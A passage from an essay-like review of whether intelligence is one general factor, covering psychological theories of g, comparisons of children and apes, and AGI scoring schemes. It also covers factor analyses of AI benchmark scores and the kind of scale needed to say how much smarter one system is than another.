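Several psychologists have argued that summarizing people's abilities as g leaves out more than it captures. Louis Thurstone, an American pioneer of factor analysis, proposed in 1938 that the mind has several primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial skill and memory, with no general factor above them. His evidence came from university students, who differ less in overall ability than the general public, which weakens correlations between tests. In later work with schoolchildren, he found that the primary abilities correlated with one another, and he accepted that there could be a general factor above them. The CHC hierarchy includes both his separate abilities and Spearman's g.

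In his theory of multiple intelligences (1983), Howard Gardner argued for separate linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily and personal intelligences, partly because brain damage can destroy one and spare another. When Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults tests of Gardner's intelligences in 2006, the mainly cognitive ones loaded strongly on g, while bodily and musical skill loaded much less. So Gardner was probably wrong that language, logic and spatial skill are independent in people, but he has a better case that some valuable skills have little to do with g.

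Robert Sternberg (1985) objected that standard tests reward analytical thinking and neglect creative and practical thinking. Nathan Brody later reanalysed data from Sternberg's test and found that scores for the three kinds of thinking correlate with one another and with ordinary intelligence tests. This is evidence against three independent intelligences, but creative and practical tests may still add useful information, since g leaves around half the variance unexplained.

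### One cause or many shared parts

A factor can be a cause of the measurements it is drawn from or just a summary of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. The readings of several poor thermometers rise and fall together because temperature causes them, and a factor analysis of the readings will recover temperature. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Factor analysis alone can't show whether g is a cause or a summary.

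Spearman thought the general factor was a cause and suggested that it was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. A single cause would explain why scores on even very different tests correlate. The main weakness of this account is that, after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the cause is.

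The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a sample of them. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 processes, equally important and equally variable, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, even though the people in this example don't differ in any general ability.

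Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g, raised three objections to Thomson:

- Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should need few processes.
- Scanning a picture and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage can cause very specific impairments, whereas sampling theory predicts general ones.

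Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of the findings behind these objections are robust. In a commentary, Tredoux (2025) makes a different criticism, that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. Thomson himself declined to claim that his model described how the mind physically works. But according to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's and Spearman's models give radically different pictures of the brain, even though they are statistically indistinguishable.

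Process overlap theory is a modern version of sampling that answers some of the objections. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) rejects the usual inference from the positive manifold to a general mental ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of process that tests draw on. Executive attention processes, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, help with tests of every sort. Other processes help only with one kind of test, such as language or spatial problems. This would explain why all tests correlate and why tests with similar content correlate more. It would also explain how a brain injury can impair one domain in particular, if it damages a process that only that domain uses.

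The theory also explains why correlations between domains are stronger among people with low scores. Weak executive attention can make someone fail a problem on any subject, so it lowers all her scores together. Kovacs and Conway simulated test results from a model with no single general ability, and a hierarchy with g at the top still fitted the data. In *What Is IQ?*, they therefore treat IQ as an index rather than a cause.

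This view is still fairly close to Spearman's, since a set of attention processes that helps with nearly every mental task is much like what many people mean by general intelligence. The disagreement is about whether general intelligence is one thing or several.

### How abilities could raise one another

Mutualism needs neither a single cause nor shared parts. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the idea from ecology, where species in a lake can all flourish because they help one another. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make her short-term memory more efficient. In their model, each ability grows according to

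d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, summed over every other ability *j*.

- *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*.
- *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows.
- *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on limits such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved.
- *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

The first term on the right gives the usual S-shaped growth curve, fast at first and then levelling off at *K*ᵢ. The second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ equals *K*ᵢ plus the total help it receives. With two abilities and links of 0.3, this gives

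*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + 0.3*x*₁.

Substituting one equation into the other gives

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + 0.3*K*₂)/0.91 and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + 0.3*K*₁)/0.91.

If both capacities are 10, both abilities end up at about 14.3. If someone's first capacity is 12 instead, her first ability reaches 16.5 and her second reaches 14.9, so she is better at both although only one capacity is higher.

If *K*₁ and *K*₂ vary independently across a population, with equal variance, the two abilities correlate at 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, because each capacity contributes to both. Factor analysis would find a general factor, even though the model contains no common cause.

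With more abilities, much weaker links are enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 independent capacities and links of only 0.05 between abilities. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted the data well. When they removed the links and instead made the capacities correlate, as a single cause would, the results looked almost the same. The pattern also held when up to about a fifth of the links were negative. Making links stronger within four groups of abilities than between them produced a hierarchy like CHC's, and weakening the links between groups made the results more like Gardner's independent intelligences.

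In the model, two people can have the same high overall score for unrelated reasons. One may have an exceptional capacity for memory and the other for language. Researchers looking for a biological quantity that both people have more of would then not find one.

The best direct evidence for mutualism comes from *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Participants with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than models based on g or on Cattell's investment theory. This is decent evidence that vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop, but the study covers only those two abilities and doesn't rule out other influences. Gilles Gignac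 has objected that g seems stable from about age three, whereas mutualism should make correlations between abilities grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute his main premise.

The equations also show that abilities can strengthen one another without growing explosively. In the two-ability example, growth levels off if the link is below 1. With 16 abilities and equal links, it levels off only if each link is below 1/15, or about 0.067. Above that, the model has no stable end point, which van der Maas and colleagues call unrealistic for people. Someone who expects a machine's abilities to grow explosively together has to argue that the links are strong enough and that nothing else limits growth.

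Test correlations probably can't settle which explanation is right. A mutualism model with equal links between abilities and a g model with equal loadings predict exactly the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a common cause, sampling and mutualism may all contribute. The answer would matter a great deal for machines. If g in people is one quantity, such as processing speed, an engineer might improve all of a machine's abilities by increasing the equivalent quantity. If the abilities correlate because they help one another as a child develops, a machine that learns differently might show none of these correlations.

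### Differences between species

The positive manifold describes differences among people, so an ability that everyone has doesn't contribute to it. Almost everyone who takes an IQ test can understand the instructions, so the ability to understand a sentence barely affects g, even though it is one of the biggest differences between a person and a chimpanzee. The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop ability scales for AI, make the same point about AI models. Factor analysis won't detect an ability if nearly all the models in a sample have it or nearly all lack it.

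A correlation between reasoning and social skill among people doesn't imply that a machine with superhuman reasoning has superhuman social skill. Similarly, people with longer arms tend to have longer legs, so one could construct a general size factor from human data, but it wouldn't predict the proportions of a kangaroo.

Other species can have a g of their own. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and learning to avoid a shock. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance. These differences among mice don't show that mice and people differ in how much they have of a single shared ability.

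In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts is larger, tested understanding of the physical world. Others, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a person's gaze, tested social skills.

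| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 68% correct | 68% correct | 59% correct |
| Social | 74% correct | 36% correct | 33% correct |

The children were well ahead only on the social tasks. If they had simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both kinds. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have specialised skills for learning from one another, and that these skills let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

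Humans ran the study's social tasks, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Adult humans are also far better than any chimpanzee at physical problems, so the even result on those problems applies only to early childhood. But if Herrmann and colleagues are right about the cause, a difference in one ability grew into a difference in nearly all of them, which is closer to mutualism than to a single quantity.

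Abilities sometimes rise together across species. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence*, found that primate species with more reports of tool use also tended to have more reports of innovation and social learning. A scale of this kind may therefore work for a group of related species, but the evidence for it has to come from comparing species, not from testing more people. AI systems need separate evidence, which researchers have begun to collect from benchmark scores.

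### From CHC to an AGI score

AI researchers have turned psychologists' lists of abilities into standards for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten abilities from CHC theory, adapts tests of each, and makes each ability worth a tenth of the total score. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

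| Ability, with a maximum of 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

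A system's scores on separate abilities are more informative than its total score. GPT-5, now an old model, got full marks for mathematics and none for tasks such as recalling what a user told it the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement, touch and bodily skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also left out specialised professional know-how, and their examples are in English. For superintelligence, the more important omission is everything above the standard they set. A model that proves major theorems can't score more than 10 for mathematics, so the total can show how far a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one.

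It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. A person who repeats a long list of digits shows that she can hold them in mind, but a language model still has the digits in its input. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as an open question that the tests' long record with people can't settle.

### How the average changes the total

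CHC theory identifies the abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight them equally to reward breadth. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66 instead of 57.

The type of average matters much more. An ordinary, or arithmetic, average lets a high score offset a low one. A geometric average multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. A harmonic average is stricter still about low scores, and the strictest option is to count only the weakest ability. Applied to the scores above, as percentages, they give:

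| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric average | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic average | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Weakest ability | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement in memory adds 3 points under one method and 54 under another. Under every method except the first, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, which is implausible.

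Fourati prefers stricter averages because he thinks a general intelligence can't be missing an essential ability. He reports a geometric average of 16 for GPT-5, starting from a slightly different total of 58. The 16 is mostly an artefact of the tiny positive number he substituted for GPT-5's zero score to avoid multiplying by zero. Substituting 1 percent would have given about 39.

His own measure averages the results of many formulas, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, and gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support for his measure, since almost any stricter formula would lower the score. Hendrycks and colleagues more usefully recommend reporting the whole profile. They warn that a system could score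 90 percent overall with no long-term memory, and would then have a kind of amnesia.

### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic eight. The paper does not combine scores on these abilities into a single total.

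They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would be ahead of the median person on this list no matter how the faculties were weighted, but someone would still have to choose how to combine the tasks within each faculty.

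Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind both started from research on human cognition, but they would credit the same system for quite different things. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind, the understanding of what other people think, 2 percent of the total and spread other social skills across several abilities. They give mathematics 10 percent, but DeepMind doesn't list it as a separate faculty. They also include speed as one of their ten abilities, which DeepMind leaves out because it depends partly on hardware.

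Burnell and colleagues also leave out creativity, which they consider hard to isolate, and propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They mention touch and smell only briefly. They expect AI systems to have abilities that fit nowhere on a human list, and give perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, as an existing example. Like the AGI score, percentiles stop being useful above the human range, because a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same result as one that beats them by a wide margin.

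The proposal contains no scores for real systems. Few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition existed when it came out. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), launched a public contest to create more.

### The ADeLe scales

The ADeLe Team start from tasks instead of people. Their system, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", has 18 scales, including attention, reasoning, metacognition and knowledge of various sciences. The researchers use written guidelines for each level of each scale to rate how much of every ability a task demands, then see how often a model succeeds as the demand rises. They predict whether the model will succeed at a new task by comparing its 18 ability levels with the task's demands.

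They tested this on 15 language models. One measure of the method is how often it predicts a higher chance of success for a task the model solves than for one it fails. Guessing would get this right half the time. On types of task it had not seen, the method was right 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence for a list of abilities than either of the other two lists has, because a poor list should predict poorly.

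The team also used the ratings to compare what 14 existing benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their tasks required. The match was only 40 percent for the best benchmark and zero for nine others.

ADeLe's scales don't depend on the spread of scores in a particular group, so in principle they could extend well beyond human level. But the researchers still chose the 18 abilities. They report that the initial list matters less than one might expect, provided that someone checks how well it predicts performance and keeps the scales that help. The first version covers only language models, not robots or systems that work with images and sound. The strongest model in the published results is OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

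## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a test. They nearly always find that models with high scores on one benchmark also score highly on the others, and the pattern is often stronger than in people. A single number therefore summarises the differences between language models quite well. It is much less clear that this number measures an ability inside the models, and it no longer works as a summary when the test-takers include people as well as models.

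### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together the three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

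The sample was small and included several sizes of the same models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Even so, models that developers had tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If all of a model's abilities came from one source, these two should not move in opposite directions.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They found only one other, smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

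Part of the difference from people comes from how the models were tested. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so its scores contain little of the random error that weakens correlations between human tests. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar, since nine of the 12 came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams and none measured spatial ability. But the verbal parts of a standard IQ test are also similar to each other, and in people they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the higher figure for models is probably not just an artefact of the testing. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or learned material.

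### Larger and newer samples

Several analyses from 2026 also found one dominant dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard that included tests of paid professional work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers agent benchmarks, which require a model to carry out tasks with software tools.

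| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods and tests differ. Zhu's 96 also includes some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

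The pattern extends to creative work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor explains 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. Removing the influence of fluid reasoning lowers this only to 76.8 percent. So the factor isn't just fluid reasoning, but it could still reflect something broader, such as model size.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. We would expect a larger gap if coding and mathematics were separate skills.

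Many benchmarks therefore provide overlapping information. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that six benchmarks on a leaderboard of 4,576 open models carry about as much information as 1.66 unrelated ones. Two of the six rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

Better evidence comes from predicting scores left out of the analysis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23 percent of the possible scores. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. A method with two underlying dimensions had a typical error of 4.6 points out of 100. They could also predict the rest of a model's scores to within about 4 points from only five well-chosen benchmarks. A pattern that appeared in the known scores only by chance would not predict the hidden ones this well.

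Zhu used a similar test to check whether one number is enough, predicting a model's score on a benchmark of professional work from its scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those scores explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. The gain was small, and it disappeared with predictors built from decision trees. A single index therefore captures most of the differences between models but probably misses a little.

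### The second dimension

Researchers disagree about what the rest contains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave high weights to tasks where a model operates a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics.

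The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect a company's priorities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, four of the top five models on the second dimension were also Claude models, but that dimension contrasts coding and long documents with web research and competition mathematics. The two sets of results agree more on which company's models stand out than on which skill makes them stand out.

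*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* identifies a different second dimension, the harness, which is the software an agent needs to pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results. When the sample included the same models with different harnesses, the first component's share fell from 74 to 67 percent, and a second component reflecting the harness accounted for 10 percent. So some of what looks like a model's ability on these tests comes from the software around it.

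### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although many scores were missing. To track changes over time, he used only four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. He divided the models with complete scores into four periods, the last of which begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

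| Period | Models | First component | Rough average for unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 60% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent is hard to interpret because the last group has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component always covers at least a third of the variance. Even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would cover around 60 percent on average. With so few models, 64 percent is compatible with either no general factor or a fairly strong one.

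Krakauer accepts that the last figure is only suggestive. He checked the larger groups by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large the components would be by chance. The first component easily exceeded the chance level in the two middle periods, and no second component exceeded it in any group he tested. He couldn't run the test on the last group.

He puts more trust in the earlier decline. With a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science questions, the first component fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, and he calls this a real divergence between developers' methods. That is plausible, but each period had only seven models with complete scores, and a single unusual model can change the result a lot. The benchmarks may also have become too easy. Once most models get nearly full marks on a test, the remaining differences are mostly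 noise, which lowers correlations even if the models haven't specialised. The first component is 79 percent in Zhu's larger sample from 2026, so there is no sign of a continuing collapse, though that sample uses different benchmarks.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks then became negative, and he concluded that models trade off strength in one area against strength in another. But the subtraction itself could produce these negative correlations. His first component is almost a plain average of the five scores, so what remains for each model has to add up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit somewhere else. With five benchmarks, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

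The variation that the general factor doesn't explain may still have a meaningful pattern. In that variation, competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic grouped with coding. But these results are poor evidence that improving one ability harms another.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can create the same kind of correlation between AI benchmarks, since later models tend to be better at everything. If release date explains half the variance on each of two benchmarks, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common. In Krakauer's data, release date explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark.

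Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer estimated the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu did the same with the 2026 leaderboard, where the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. That change is very uncertain, with a range from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Both analyses suggest that the general factor remains after correcting for the trend over time but is weaker than it first appears.

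This correction can also remove too much, as Zhu points out. If developers had spent years improving a single underlying ability, that ability would have risen with release date, and subtracting the trend would remove much of it. The corrected figures therefore don't show how much of the factor is real.

Size has a similar effect, because a larger model usually beats a smaller one at most tasks. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 language and reasoning tasks and found that controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size.

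In a standard analysis of Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. In his own model, which includes size and rescales the scores, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the result doesn't establish his claim that size created it. It does show how much the number of factors can depend on a technical choice such as rescaling.

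Krakauer points to two further problems. The first is that language models learn from largely the same internet text. Someone who reads more of an encyclopedia will know more history and more chemistry, even though neither subject helps with the other. Similarly, a model that learns more from the shared text could improve on many benchmarks without improving in general ability.

The second is that developers know the benchmarks in advance and work to improve their scores. A rich company can pay for separate work on mathematics, coding and science, while a poorer one may afford little of each. The rich company's model will then be ahead on all three, and factor analysis will find a general factor that comes from the difference in budgets. Psychologists face this problem much less, because nobody designs people to do well on a list of tests.

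### Adding people to the scale

The samples so far contain only AI models, so they can't show whether people belong on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab addressed this in September 2026 by adding groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

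No single scale can represent both, because it would give each benchmark one level of difficulty, and the puzzles would have to be either easier or harder than the science questions for everyone. The lab's one-scale version avoided the conflict by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

It then built a model with four abilities, in which a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This model was much better than a single scale at predicting held-out scores. The researchers named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

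| Axis | Typical tests | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, including Chollet's ARC benchmarks | Probably above the average person, around the level of a skilled generalist, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, very hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | Reaching the level of a skilled generalist |
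| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The lead in science partly reflects what the tests measure. On one set of graduate-level questions, the best model scored 95 percent, experts in the relevant field 81 percent, and skilled generalists 22 percent, which is worse than guessing. These questions favour anyone who remembers a great deal across many fields. A high score doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question or run an experiment.

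The exact positions in the table are uncertain. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and a typical test-taker had scores on about six benchmarks. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the last.

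Both assumptions are reasonable, but they build in some of what a study of general ability might test. The first is that some groups of people dominate others, and the second encourages a model's abilities to rise together. The number of axes is also not a finding about minds. The researchers tried three axes with the same assumptions, and different runs still produced different axes.

Even with four axes, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. The main conclusion, that neither people nor machines are ahead on every kind of test, is more certain than these details because it doesn't depend on the four-axis model. The raw scores show people ahead on one kind of test and machines ahead on another.

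This may be temporary. If recent trends continue, the lab expects models to match domain experts on fluid intelligence in spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. If a system were ahead of every human group on all four axes, we could rank it above them on this list of abilities without a common scale.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores on AI benchmarks would correlate strongly. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. This is close to Spearman's view of g in people.

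In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of the abilities. The general factor would be just as visible in the data, but the AI market would cause it, rather than anything in the models.

AlphaGo became superhuman at Go but couldn't do anything else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text let them outperform specialised programs at many language tasks without separate training for each.

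More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI counts the second component, which picks out Claude models, as a little evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic's hard work on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if performance depended mostly on one general ability. But this data might also improve performance elsewhere, so the spending alone doesn't settle the question. Both explanations can also be partly true, with one kind of training helping many tasks but not all.

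To test whether the general factor is deep or contingent, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures an unusual skill with questions no model has seen in training. If the factor is deep, models with high general scores should do well on this benchmark too. If it is contingent, they should have little advantage, because nobody has invested in developing that skill.

It is hard to tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because outsiders don't know what the training data contains. A task that looks strange to them may be common in that data. Benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which could make contingent abilities look more common than they are.

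Haznitrama and colleagues' study is a small test of this idea. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The other two involved searching boxes for hidden tokens and noticing when the rule for sorting cards had changed. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts.

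But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning in people, had almost no correlation with general performance (0.09). In the six models tested on both, they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. This fits the idea that visual reasoning is a separate ability that developers had not yet improved along with the rest. With only ten models, though, the true correlation between Raven's scores and general performance could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result doesn't rule out a strong link.

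A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, giving one extra training in a single skill, and comparing the copies on unrelated tasks. The deep explanation predicts gains on all of those tasks, while the contingent explanation predicts gains only on the trained skill. Unlike another survey of benchmark scores, this experiment would keep the release date, model size and most of the training data the same.

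## Is there a scale that says how much smarter one system is?

A ranking can put one system above another without showing how big the gap is. Many claims about superintelligence depend on the size of that gap. Bostrom's definition requires a system to exceed humans "greatly", and the equation for exponential self-improvement, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, requires intelligence to be a quantity that can be multiplied.

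### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as the Kelvin scale, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another.

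The claim "this model is smarter than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. The claim "progress is speeding up" requires an interval scale, and "intelligence doubles every year" requires a ratio scale. Suppose a company releases one model a year, each better than the last, and three researchers score the models differently.

| Year | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
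| 1 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 93.75 |

Progress looks steady to the first researcher, exponential to the second and nearly stalled to the third. All three rank the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the order who is right.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every current measure of AI leaves us in this position. We have to infer the ability a test measures from the score, and then infer the ability we care about from the one the test measures. Both inferences can be rough if we only want to rank systems, but they must be nearly exact if we want to know how much better one system is than another. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that she is 50 percent better.

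The value of an extra point also varies by task. An autopilot that works 99 percent of the time is useless, so nearly all the value is in the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough in only 1 percent of its attempts might still change the world.

Chess ratings work better, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64 percent, whatever their two ratings are. But Lewis objects that the best chess programs never lose to people, so measuring them by their odds of winning would make them infinitely better, even though much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

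### The Epoch Capabilities Index

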